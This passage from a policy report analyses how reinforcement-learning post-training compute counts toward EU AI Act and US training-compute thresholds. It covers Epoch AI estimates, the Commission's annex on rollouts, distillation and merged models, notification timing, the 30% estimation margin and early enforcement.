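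The study also found that the same amount of reinforcement learning achieves more with a better base model. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey since updated, reports that the mixture-of-experts model matched and then passed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Longer answers and larger batches raised the maximum performance but slowed the early gains.

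OpenAI's and DeepSeek's charts look more favourable. Epoch AI reads them as roughly log-linear, meaning each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points. Over a limited range, a log-linear trend is hard to tell from an S-curve, because the middle of an S-curve is nearly straight when compute is plotted on a log scale. But the two predict different results for much larger runs, since a log-linear trend has no ceiling.

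The philosopher Toby Ord is more pessimistic. His *How well does RL scale* argues that most of the gains from reinforcement learning come from teaching models to use longer reasoning, and that the improvement is modest when answer length is fixed. On this view, reinforcement learning mainly shifts compute use to when the model answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that harder tasks often need more steps anyway, that the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly, and that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales. Much of the evidence also comes from o1 and o3, and developers have probably become more efficient since then.

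In newer results from Xiaomi, Pro's score on DeepSWE, a test of programming agents, rose from 58.4 to 72.6 during reinforcement learning, and Flash's rose from 48.7 to 65.7. Both improved steadily as spending rose. Flash had used a little over half as much pre-training compute as Pro, yet $0.9 million of reinforcement learning raised its score well above Pro's starting score. Xiaomi's grading also favoured shorter solutions, so longer answers may explain less of the gain than they did for the first reasoning models. The scores alone don't establish this, because they don't control for answer length.

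### Which models cross a threshold because of post-training

Epoch AI lists 33 models that it believes used at least 10^25 FLOP. It estimates that two of them, Grok 3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26), used more than 10^26. Grok 4, which appears in Epoch AI's later summary but not in the list, brings that number to at least three. The list ends in mid-2025 and had not changed by November 2026, so the true numbers are almost certainly higher. Epoch AI also names 22 models that it thinks used less than 10^25 FLOP, though it can't rule out that they reached it.

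Epoch AI rates only 9 of the 33 entries as high-precision, usually because the developer disclosed the number of parameters and the amount of training data. It rates another 14 as low-precision and 10 as speculative. Every entry for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google is low-precision or speculative. Eight of the speculative entries, including o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no numerical estimate. Epoch AI includes o1 and o3 because OpenAI probably built them on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o and had enough chips for training on this scale.

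The list can't show directly how many models post-training has pushed over a threshold. Epoch AI doesn't count later versions of a model separately, and its *Estimation* explains that the database records fine-tuning compute in a separate column from the main total. A March 2026 copy on DataHub also has columns for post-training and for the compute used to produce synthetic data. Comparing only the main total with a legal threshold may therefore leave out operations that the law includes.

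When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI often infers compute from benchmark scores. It tested this method on models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Some errors would have put a model on the wrong side of the European threshold. The method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Qwen2.5-72B, which used 7.9 × 10^24, and 2 × 10^25 for a Llama 3 model that used 6.3 × 10^24. Epoch AI doesn't use the method for reasoning models such as o1, in which post-training matters most, because their scores may follow a different relationship with training compute.

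Epoch AI's estimates can also conflict with one another. Its list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, below the American threshold of 10^26. But in its article on GPT-5, Epoch AI expects that GPT-4.5 cost slightly less than Grok 4, which cost around $500 million and used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the two companies paid similar prices for compute, GPT-4.5 would have used well over 10^26 FLOP. Even estimates labeled "confident" in the database may be off by a factor of three in either direction, an error far larger than most of the post-training shares that developers have reported.

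Post-training is most likely to determine whether a model crosses a threshold if pre-training ended somewhat below it or if the model had an unusually large amount of later training. The table compares the post-training compute four models would need to reach a threshold with the amount the evidence suggests they used. Percentages are relative to pre-training compute.

| Model | Estimated pre-training | Next threshold | Later training needed to cross | Estimated later training |
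|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3 × 10^24 | 10^25 | 233% | 1% to 20% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 7.6 × 10^24 | 10^25 | 32% | 1% to 12%, plus mid-training |
| Composer 2.5 | At least 3 × 10^24 | 10^25 | At most 233% | About 570% |
| GPT-5 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 163% | Unpublished |

R1 is below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP on every estimate. MiMo-V2.6-Pro could be above or below it. If its reinforcement learning compute was at the top of the estimated range, about 6 trillion tokens of mid-training, a fifth of what Xiaomi used for pre-training, would bring it to the threshold. How mid-training is counted could therefore matter more for this model than how rollouts are counted.

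Composer 2.5 is the clearest case of a model that crosses the European threshold because of later training. Its base model comes from the Kimi K2 family, whose original pre-training took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If that was at most 15% of the finished model's compute, the total is at least 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the threshold. This conclusion depends on DataCamp's estimate and on whether the law adds the compute Cursor used to the compute Moonshot used.

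Whether GPT-5 reaches the 10^26 FLOP threshold in the American laws may depend on its post-training, and only OpenAI has the records to settle the question. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. Epoch AI puts GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so GPT-5 would need another 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP to reach the threshold. But Epoch AI inferred the GPT-4o figure from benchmark scores. If that figure is off by the method's average error, the post-training GPT-5 would need is 20% of pre-training compute if the figure is too low, or 480% if it is too high.

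A broader definition of training could add more operations than reinforcement learning does. Denain and Wu compared companies' total spending on research compute with the estimated cost of the final training runs for their released models. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of the total at OpenAI in 2024, and for 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so they probably account for a smaller share of operations than of spending. Even so, counting synthetic data or some of the experiments could raise a model's total substantially.

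## What the European Union counts

European Union law counts the computing used to generate most private synthetic data, but not the computing used for failed experiments. Both rules come from an annex to the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI models. The annex covers some parts of reinforcement learning, such as reward models, but doesn't name the method, so applying it to a reinforcement-learning run takes some interpretation.

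### The Act, the recital and the annex

Article 51(2) of the AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk when the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The article doesn't specify what that amount includes.

Under Recital 111, training compute includes compute used before deployment for activities and methods "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model". The recital gives pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data only as examples, which leaves room for other methods, including reinforcement learning. Recitals help courts interpret a law, but they don't create duties of their own.

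The annex is the most detailed source but has the least legal force. The European Commission acknowledges that its guidelines don't bind providers and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a developer that counts differently will probably have to defend its figure. Enforcement has already begun. The AI Office, the Commission department responsible for these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

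The European Commission published the guidelines on 18 July 2025 and appears not to have amended them since. Its publication page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), lists no later version. *EU AI Act News* (2026), a July 2026 update from the law firm Mayer Brown, dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026 in one place and 28 April 2026 in another. The content it describes matches the 2025 text, so those dates are probably mistakes or refer to web page updates.

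### Two meanings of training compute

The European Commission uses "training compute" in two senses. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it means the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". For a model with systemic risk, or to find out whether a model has it, the developer has to use a broader measure, cumulative training compute. This generally includes "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities".

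The two totals can differ greatly. Suppose a developer trains a new model with 8 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of private text, all generated by a larger model with 100 billion parameters. Updating the small model takes about 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP, and generating the text takes about 4 × 10^23. If the narrow total includes only the updates, the model is just under the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models. Its cumulative training compute, which includes both, is about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly five times as much.

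It isn't clear whether generating rollouts contributes "directly" to parameter updates. The Commission's rule on synthetic data refers only to cumulative training compute, which suggests that generating text falls outside the narrow sense. But Erben and colleagues, who use nearly the same phrase, include reinforcement-learning loops because the rollouts depend on the model's current state and are of little use for training another model. The question rarely matters at 10^23 FLOP, which most commercial language models pass during pre-training. It could matter more for the one-third criterion, which applies when another company modifies a model.

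### What the cumulative total includes

The Commission decided it couldn't write a complete list because training methods are too varied and change too quickly, so the annex combines the general rule with examples.

| Computing | Counts toward 10^25? | Reason in the annex |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and other parameter updates | Yes | It contributes to the model's capabilities |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes | The developer needed all the samples to select the best |
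| Training weights that the developer merges, averages or starts from | Yes | None |
| Generating publicly accessible synthetic data | No | It may look the same as other public data |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) | No | They don't improve the model |
| Exploratory research and failed synthetic-data experiments | No | They help only through what people learn |
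| Training the parent model used in distillation | No | None |
| Training reward models and value models | No | None |
| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | No | None |

Developers "need not" include the items marked "No", but nothing in the annex prohibits it. This may help a developer that has only a total number of chip-hours and can't easily separate them by type of work. Two developers could also report different totals for identical training while both following the guidelines.

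Under the annex, any compute that contributes directly to parameter updates counts, whatever its purpose. This includes safety training, such as reinforcement learning that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. The rule largely rules out a developer's argument from the recital that safety training shouldn't count because it is not "intended to enhance the capabilities" of the model. Erben and colleagues also advise against exempting safety training, because it can improve a model's capabilities and is often hard to tell apart from other training.

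If a developer generates 100 synthetic samples and trains on the best 10, the Commission's example counts the compute used to generate all 100. The EU AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), the draft released for comment that April, was less definite. The office recognised that a company using another company's data or model might not know how many samples had been discarded, and proposed accepting reasonable estimates. The final annex no longer mentions this problem, but providers may still choose their own estimation method.

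Erben and colleagues recommended excluding the compute used to generate any synthetic data that could be reused to train other models, because generating it resembles preparing an ordinary dataset. They acknowledged that recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. The Commission followed the recital and made an exception only for public data. A company that buys a private synthetic dataset therefore has to include the compute the seller used to generate it, even if the seller won't disclose the amount.

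The annex also has no rule for dividing the compute used to generate a dataset among the models trained on it. If a company uses 10^24 FLOP to generate private data and trains five models on it, the most natural reading adds 10^24 FLOP to each model's total. This is consistent with using compute as a proxy for capability, since each model learned from all the data, but the sum of the five totals would overstate the compute used.

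The rule on experiments changed after the consultation. The AI Office had proposed leaving out work done before the large pre-training run, such as prototypes, small test runs and tuning of the training settings. The final version instead leaves out work that improves the model only through lessons people learn from it. This suits reinforcement learning better, since developers often test reward schemes after pre-training, and those tests can stay out of the total. But if a developer trains the final model on rollouts from a test, the compute used to generate them should count, because the rollouts improve the model directly.

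The exclusion for evaluations is also limited, covering only "purely diagnostic" work. If a developer runs an evaluation to find a model's weaknesses and then fine-tunes the model on its best answers, the compute used to produce those answers probably counts, because they have become training data.

Erben and colleagues support the Commission's rule that operations count equally in every number format, because models trained with the same number of operations at 16-bit and 32-bit precision perform almost equally well. They make an exception for models such as BitNet, which replaces most multiplications with much simpler operations on one-bit values. For these models, they suggest lowering the usual 6 operations per parameter per token to as little as 0.16. But they derived this figure from energy use rather than a count of operations, so it fits poorly with the Commission's rule. The annex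 doesn't explain how to count whole-number arithmetic, which is not floating-point arithmetic.

Erben and colleagues also proposed letting developers leave techniques out of their detailed tracking if those techniques together used less than 20% of total training compute, unless the regulator asked about them. Most of the reinforcement-learning runs whose compute can be estimated from developers' descriptions would have qualified. The Commission didn't adopt this exemption, so even a small run counts in principle.

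### Applying the rules to reinforcement learning

The April draft named reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example of training that counts. In this method, the scores come from people's preferences or from a model that imitates them. The Commission dropped the example from the final annex without explanation. It probably didn't intend to exclude the method, because reinforcement learning updates parameters and the new general rule is at least as broad as the draft's wording.

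Other documents offer little further guidance. The European Commission's FAQ explains both thresholds but does not discuss reinforcement learning. *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final guidelines by the law firm Orrick, covers the new exclusions but not their effect on reinforcement learning. Erben and colleagues considered the subject most closely, but wrote that they had "limited insight" into how reinforcement learning improves reasoning and would need more technical details to give definitive guidance.

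The table separates what the annex states from what it only implies.

| Step | Treatment | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the model | Counts | Stated |
| Generating rollouts used for updates | Counts | Implied by the synthetic-data rule |
| Generating rollouts that the developer discards | Counts | Implied by the synthetic-data rule |
| Running a reference model | Probably counts | Implied by the general rule |
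| Running a reward model or other grader | Probably counts | Implied by the general rule |
| Running a value model | Probably counts | Implied by the general rule |
| Training a reward or value model | Excluded | Stated |
| Recomputing intermediate results | Excluded | Stated |
| Evaluating the model during the run | Excluded if purely diagnostic | Stated |
| Running programs that the model writes | Unclear | Not covered |

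A rollout fits the ordinary meaning of synthetic data because a model generates it. A developer would gain little by arguing that the term covers only datasets prepared in advance and that rollouts are instead part of the training process, because compute used in that process falls even more clearly under the general rule. In the earlier worked example, counting all the rollouts puts the model over the threshold.

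Discarded rollouts closely resemble the 90 rejected samples in the Commission's example. The comparison is weaker when the developer drops every rollout for a task because they all failed, since nothing from that task reaches the model. But the rule covers discarded data and doesn't require each task to produce something useful. The exclusion for failed experiments doesn't fit discarded rollouts well, because automatic filtering during a run doesn't usually teach the developer anything. A developer that abandons a whole run and uses only the lessons from it has a much stronger case for exclusion.

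Publishing rollouts might let a developer exclude the compute used to generate them. The exclusion for public synthetic data doesn't depend on who generated the data or when it became public. Read literally, it covers rollouts that a developer generates privately, trains on and then releases. The Commission's reason for the exclusion doesn't apply here, because the developer can easily identify its own data. The Commission could therefore reasonably reject this approach, but it would have to rely on the exclusion's purpose rather than its wording. Publication would also help competitors, who could train on the same rollouts.

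Conversations with customers raise the opposite problem. If a developer trains on answers that its chatbot has already given to users, the synthetic-data rule seems to cover the compute that produced them, even though its original purpose was to serve customers. Recital 111 supports a narrower reading, since it refers to activities "intended to enhance" a model's capabilities. The annex doesn't settle the matter, which could become important for developers that use many customer conversations for reinforcement learning.

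**Graders and reference models.** The exclusion for reward models covers only the compute used to train them. The annex doesn't mention the compute used to run them to score rollouts. That compute probably counts under the general rule, because the scores determine how the model's parameters change. The exclusion for evaluations doesn't fit, since scoring during training is not purely diagnostic.

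Erben and colleagues reach the same result for models that a developer runs without training them further. They would count the operations used to run a frozen preference model, which predicts which answers people will prefer, but not those used to train it. They would exclude the operations used to produce ratings collected in advance, because other developers could reuse those ratings. The annex has no such exclusion, so a developer that buys ratings for a private dataset may still have to count the operations used to produce them.

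Erben and colleagues use Tülu 405B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, to show how they treat reference models. Its developers used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model during the updates. A frozen reference model processes the same answers to provide a baseline for each update. Erben and colleagues count this pass because the baseline is useful only for training that model. Updates and reference passes together took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute used for pre-training. Counting the reference passes therefore made almost no difference to Tülu's total, but it would matter more in a long reinforcement-learning run.

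**Value models.** In the earlier estimate for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a value model as large as the main one added six operations per parameter per token. The exclusion covers training the value model, so most or all of those six operations are not counted. Any separate pass to generate the value model's predictions probably counts, for the same reason that running a reward model does.

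Under the annex, this exclusion applies "whether or not" the value or reward model coincides with the model being trained. But developers sometimes build a value model and the main model on the same parameters, so training the value model also updates the main model. Excluding that training conflicts with the Commission's aim of counting all direct updates. The wording may be meant to prevent double counting when one model has two roles. A cautious developer would count every update to the shared parameters once.

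**Code and tools.** The general rule could cover running the model's code or a simulation, since the results affect the model's score. The threshold measures floating-point operations. Compiling a program or running ordinary software tests uses relatively few of them, but a physics simulation could use many more. The Commission has not explained whether a developer should add these operations to those performed by AI models.

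### Merged models and inherited weights

When a developer merges several models, averages their weights or uses an existing model as the starting point for a new one, the European Commission requires the developer to include the compute used to train the original weights.

Merging models has become a practical way to combine skills from separate reinforcement-learning runs. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, makes two copies, and trains one on mathematics and the other on programming, using 7 × 10^23 FLOP for each. The developer then merges the copies by averaging their weights. The total is 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP if the shared pre-training counts once, but counting it for each copy would raise the total to 1.74 × 10^25, well over the threshold.

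The annex doesn't directly address shared pre-training. Counting it once is the more natural reading, because the operations happened only once. Erben and colleagues also recommend this, warning that counting merged models in full exaggerates the gain in capability and could discourage developers from using a helpful technique.

They depart further from the Commission when a developer combines several models that have no shared pre-training into one. If a developer uses ten separately trained models as the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, and each took 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the Commission's rule gives a total of at least 2 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest model's total, 2 × 10^24, because combining the models doesn't necessarily create new abilities. They concede that developers could exploit this approach to hide compute, though they had seen no evidence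 of it. The April draft mentioned mixture-of-experts models. The final annex does not, but its wording about integrating existing weights is broad enough to cover them.

### Why distillation produces a much lower total

A distilled model doesn't receive its parent's weights, and its compute total excludes the compute used to train the parent. The excluded amount can be large. In the earlier example, if the larger model that wrote the 8-billion-parameter model's training text had taken 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, none of that would count toward the smaller model's total.

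| How the developer makes the small model | Cumulative training compute |
|---|---|
| Trains new weights on the parent's public outputs | 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Trains new weights on the parent's private outputs | 5 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Cuts the parent down to 8 billion parameters and trains it on the same private outputs | 2.05 × 10^25 FLOP |

The third model has about 40 times the cumulative compute of the second, though both are the same size and learned from the same text. The third would be over the systemic-risk threshold, and the second would be far below it. The third model keeps only 8% of the parent's parameters, but the annex has no method for assigning it a share of the parent's training compute. Splitting the compute in proportion to parameters would be hard to justify anyway, because the parent learned all its parameters together.

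The Commission doesn't explain why it treats the two methods so differently. One possible practical reason is that a company that distils another company's model may have no way of knowing how the parent was trained. Erben and colleagues mention UltraFeedback, a dataset built with outputs from 17 models, many of them closed. They also argue that it is extremely difficult to work out how much of a parent's training compute is reflected in the quality of its outputs. Both problems remain when a company starts from another developer's weights, but the company then receives the direct product of the earlier training.

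The same distinction applies to the smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. The compute used to train R1, including all of its reinforcement learning, doesn't count toward their totals. Alibaba's and Meta's pre-training compute does count, because the smaller models started from those companies' weights. The compute used to generate R1's answers also counts, unless the answers are publicly accessible. Separate rules on modification determine whether DeepSeek takes on a provider's duties for the smaller models.

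Distillation sometimes trains the smaller model on the parent's probabilities for each possible next token instead of on finished text. The probabilities provide more information because they include likely alternatives. Erben and colleagues would count the operations used to calculate the probabilities during training, but not those used to train a frozen parent. The annex doesn't mention probabilities, but they are outputs that the smaller model learns from, so the general rule points to the same answer.

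*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) suggests that the original model's compute counts toward smaller versions that a developer makes through distillation or quantisation. This is consistent with the annex for quantisation, because quantisation stores a model's existing weights with less precise numbers. For distillation, it conflicts with the explicit exclusion of the parent's training.

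The commentary may still be right about some models that a company distils from its own larger ones. The European Commission treats later development by the same provider as part of the original model's lifecycle, and mentions distillation as one reason it is hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. If a small version is legally the same model as its parent, the parent's systemic-risk status would cover it, whatever its own compute total. However, the Commission also considers that a model's lifecycle starts with its large pre-training run, and a small model with new weights may have had one of its own. The guidelines contain no example that resolves this conflict, so a company that distils a small model from one it has already reported to the AI Office can't assume that a low compute total exempts the small model from the duties that apply to its parent.

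## When the European count starts, is reported and is checked

The European Commission treats everything a provider builds from one large pre-training run as a single model. The model's compute total therefore keeps growing after release, and reinforcement learning can take the total past 10^25 FLOP long after customers have started using the model. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, a period that can begin before the model reaches the threshold.

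### One pre-training run, one model

The European Commission defines a model's lifecycle as starting with the large pre-training run, which excludes small experimental runs beforehand. The lifecycle includes all later development by the provider, or by someone working on its behalf, both before and after the model goes on the market. Some earlier compute still counts toward the total, such as the operations the provider used to generate private synthetic data for pre-training.

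Suppose a company pre-trains a base model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, fine-tunes it with a negligible amount of compute, and sells it as a chat model. Over the next year it trains two reasoning models, each starting from the previous release.

| Release | Training added | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model | Pre-training: 8 × 10^24 FLOP | 8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| First reasoning model | Reinforcement learning: 10^24 FLOP | 9 × 10^24 FLOP |
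| Second reasoning model | More reinforcement learning: 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP |

Under the Commission's rule, the three products are versions of one model, which crosses the threshold while the company is training the second reasoning model. If the company could count only the training it added for each product, none would reach the threshold.

According to the European Commission's FAQ, developers often make small changes to a model after release, and sometimes they do substantial post-training and sell the result under a new name. The Commission found no good way to decide which changes are large enough to create a new model, so for now it counts every version as the same model to give companies legal certainty. This seems to extend the systemic-risk duties to the old chat model too, if the company still sells it, although training its own weights took only 8 × 10^24 FLOP.

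The rule is harder to apply when versions branch. Instead of building the second reasoning model, the company might make two copies of the first and train each further with 8 × 10^23 FLOP, one on mathematics and the other on programming. Including the first model's training, each copy would have taken 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP. But if both copies count as the same model, the training for both seems to belong in one total of 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP. The guidelines don't address this case. The lower figure fits the purpose of the threshold better, because neither copy learned anything from the other's training.

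Treating versions as one model can also delay a provider's duties. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. This deadline covers a model's entire lifecycle, and a version released today may still qualify for it, according to the Commission's FAQ. If OpenAI built GPT-5 on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as SemiAnalysis reports, OpenAI would have until August 2027 to comply for GPT-5 as well. A company that pre-trains a new base model does not get this delay, even if the new model uses less compute.

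### Training after release

Recital 111 describes cumulative compute as including work done "prior to deployment", which fits awkwardly with this rule. A provider could argue that the count stops at first release. In the example, the total would then stay at 8 × 10^24 FLOP whatever the company did afterwards.

The European Commission quotes the phrase in its annex but doesn't use it as a cut-off. It tells providers to monitor their compute throughout the lifecycle so that they know if the total crosses the threshold, which would make little sense if training after release didn't count. The text of the Act mostly supports counting that training. Article 51 sets no end date, and the word "includes" in the recital suggests a list of examples rather than a limit.

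Treating each reasoning model as a new model with its own deployment date wouldn't keep the provider below the threshold, because the annex adds the compute behind any weights that a developer starts from. The second reasoning model would have a total of 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP before its own release. The total stays below the threshold only if all three products are one model and training after the first release doesn't count. Under that reading, a company could release a lightly trained base model and then do any amount of reinforcement learning on it without that training counting toward the threshold. A court would probably be reluctant to accept that result, but it would also have to give the words "prior to deployment" some meaning. No court has yet ruled on the question.

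### When the provider has to notify

The European Commission expects providers to estimate a model's training compute before pre-training begins. The estimate should include planned reinforcement learning, since the annex covers compute that "will contribute" to the model's capabilities. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the provider has to tell the Commission promptly and can take no more than two weeks to do so. Otherwise, the provider must keep tracking the compute it has used and the compute it expects to use.

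Under Article 52 of the Act, the two-week notification period runs from when the model meets the threshold or when it "becomes known that it will be met". The Commission considers that a provider may have to notify once it can reasonably foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to cross the threshold. Erben and colleagues had proposed notification when a provider commits resources to pre-training. They had also asked for more clarity about how certain the provider must be, but the Commission's wording doesn't specify a probability.

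A company may decide how much reinforcement learning to do only after seeing how well the first rounds work. In the example, the company planned 8 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning, so it didn't have to notify. Later it approves another 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, to run at a steady pace for 90 days starting immediately. The total will cross 10^25 FLOP on day 60, but the company knows this on the day it approves the work, so its deadline to notify is day 14. If it had started without a planned end point and had no reason to expect a crossing, it would have until day 74.

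Splitting the work into smaller approvals may not postpone the deadline, because the company has to monitor its expected compute as well as its approved compute. If it plans three rounds of 5 × 10^23 FLOP and only the third takes the total above the threshold, an internal plan for all three could start the two-week period before anyone approves the third.

The other duties for systemic-risk models apply from day 60, when the model crosses the threshold. The company must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack. Because the model is already on sale, the company can't prepare for these duties before release. If it had published the weights under a free and open-source licence, it would also lose the exemption that such models have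 from some documentation duties.

If a company fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model as having systemic risk and fine the company, and the duties still date from when the model met the legal condition. The rules took effect on 2 August 2025. For models that were already trained, in training or planned on that date and due for release afterward, the Commission expected companies to notify it within two weeks of the rules taking effect.

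### What the notification contains

The European Commission requires providers to submit notifications through EU SEND, a secure document platform. A notification triggered by compute should give the estimated total in FLOP to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25. It should also describe how the provider made the estimate and any approximations it used where precise information wasn't available.

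The European Commission doesn't ask for a separate figure for reinforcement learning, and rounding can hide a small run. Totals are reported to two significant figures, which just above the threshold means to the nearest 10^24 FLOP. A provider could therefore report 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP both before and after adding 3 × 10^23 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The provider's description of its method, if detailed enough, may show whether the total includes rollouts or reference passes.

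Providers can use any estimation method they believe is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. The Commission allows this margin because precise figures can be hard to obtain, especially before training is complete. It expects providers to document their assumptions, method and uncertainties.

For the company's original plan of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the margin is 2.7 × 10^24, nearly three times the compute planned for reinforcement learning. The true total could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25. For any reported figure between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, the true total could be on the other side of the threshold.

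The 30% margin applies to total compute, not to each stage of training, so an estimate could leave out reinforcement learning and still be within it. In the earlier worked example, pre-training took 9 × 10^24 FLOP and reinforcement learning took 1.6 × 10^24. A provider that reported only pre-training would be wrong by 18% of its reported figure, but the model would be counted as below the threshold when its actual total is above it. Leaving out reinforcement learning would exceed the margin only if it took more than 30% as much compute as pre-training, and most of the shares that developers have disclosed are well below that.

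This doesn't make the omission lawful. The margin depends on the provider's "best judgement", and a provider that knowingly leaves out operations that should be counted isn't giving its best judgement of the total. The margin also doesn't move the threshold, which the Act sets at 10^25 FLOP without any tolerance. An honest provider with two plausible estimates is a harder case. If the hardware method gives 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP, the architecture method gives 8.5 × 10^24 and the true figure is 10^25, both estimates are within the margin. They differ by a factor of 1.4, the average gap that Erben and colleagues found between the methods. The guidelines don't specify which estimate to use when only one is over the threshold.

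### Contesting the presumption

A provider above the threshold can argue in its notification that its model is an exception and doesn't present systemic risks. The most direct argument is that the model lacks "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission puts the burden of proof on the provider and will assess whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

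The provider should supply actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission strongly advises it to describe other factors that affect capability too, including the model's size, its training techniques and the tools it will use. Safety measures don't help the provider's case because, in the Commission's view, a model with safeguards still presents systemic risk, which the provider has to keep managing.

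The comparison changes over time because the Commission doesn't tie "most advanced" to a fixed level of capability. The Commission also considers how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold. The second reasoning model in the example, at 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, barely exceeds it, while Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is nearly fifty times as high. The small excess would help the company's case, but reinforcement learning could weaken that case by bringing a small model close to the leading models in mathematics or programming. The guidelines don't specify how many such abilities a model needs to count as one of the most advanced.

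Forecasts are also difficult to make when the Commission wants them. A provider that notifies before pre-training has no base model to test. Khatri and colleagues fitted scaling curves that can predict the results of a long reinforcement-learning run, but only from the early part of that run. The Commission allows for this by considering evidence that a provider sends after its notification, and its decision may include conditions for a later reassessment.

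The duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments. Before rejecting them, it has to send the provider a draft decision and hear its response. If it accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify again if the facts behind the decision change substantially. Further reinforcement learning could easily cause such a change, as MiMo-V2.6-Pro's gains in programming suggest.

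A model below 10^25 FLOP can still face these duties, because the Commission can designate any model whose capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The Commission notes in its FAQ that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. Developers often use reinforcement learning to improve these abilities, so the Commission could designate a capable agent even if its counted compute is below the threshold. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give new reasons.

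### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and order providers to reduce risks. It can also restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Providers can be fined for breaching the main duties and for answering information requests falsely, incompletely or misleadingly, so a false compute figure in such an answer is itself grounds for a fine.

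To check a compute total, the Commission could ask for chip logs, token counts and training plans, then repeat the calculation. Testing the finished model is less useful because it measures what the model can do, not how many operations went into it. Erben and colleagues discuss comparing the two estimation methods, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters. Comparing the methods works only for training that the provider has declared, while whistleblowers or cluster records could also reveal concealed runs. The AI Office has already opened a secure channel for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

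The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as the office's first choice, with formal powers for cases where these aren't sufficient. Providers that don't follow the EU's voluntary code of practice can expect more questions, including about changes they make to a model during its lifecycle. The office could learn about later reinforcement learning through those questions, even if the provider never sent a notification.

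The AI Office has few people for this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the responsible unit had 36 staff just before its enforcement powers took effect. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites Pour Demain, a think tank, which recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported that the Commission was recruiting in August. By October, the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. A panel of 60 independent experts also advises the office and national authorities.

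The first formal requests for information went to more than 30 providers in August. Cornelißen quotes a Commission spokesman as saying that one set of questions covered safety and security and another covered copyright and transparency. Mätzler adds that the office expected providers to have already checked whether their models met the systemic-risk criteria, and that it sent extra questions to providers of systemic-risk models. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, but about safety incidents.

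The Commission has been able to decide on rebuttals and designations since August 2025, a year before it could issue fines. By early December 2026 it appeared not to have published any notification, designation or decision that depended on compute, and its announcement that enforcement had begun mentions none. Providers may well have sent notifications, which the Commission keeps confidential, and the AI Office has confirmed that it has received information from them since 2025.

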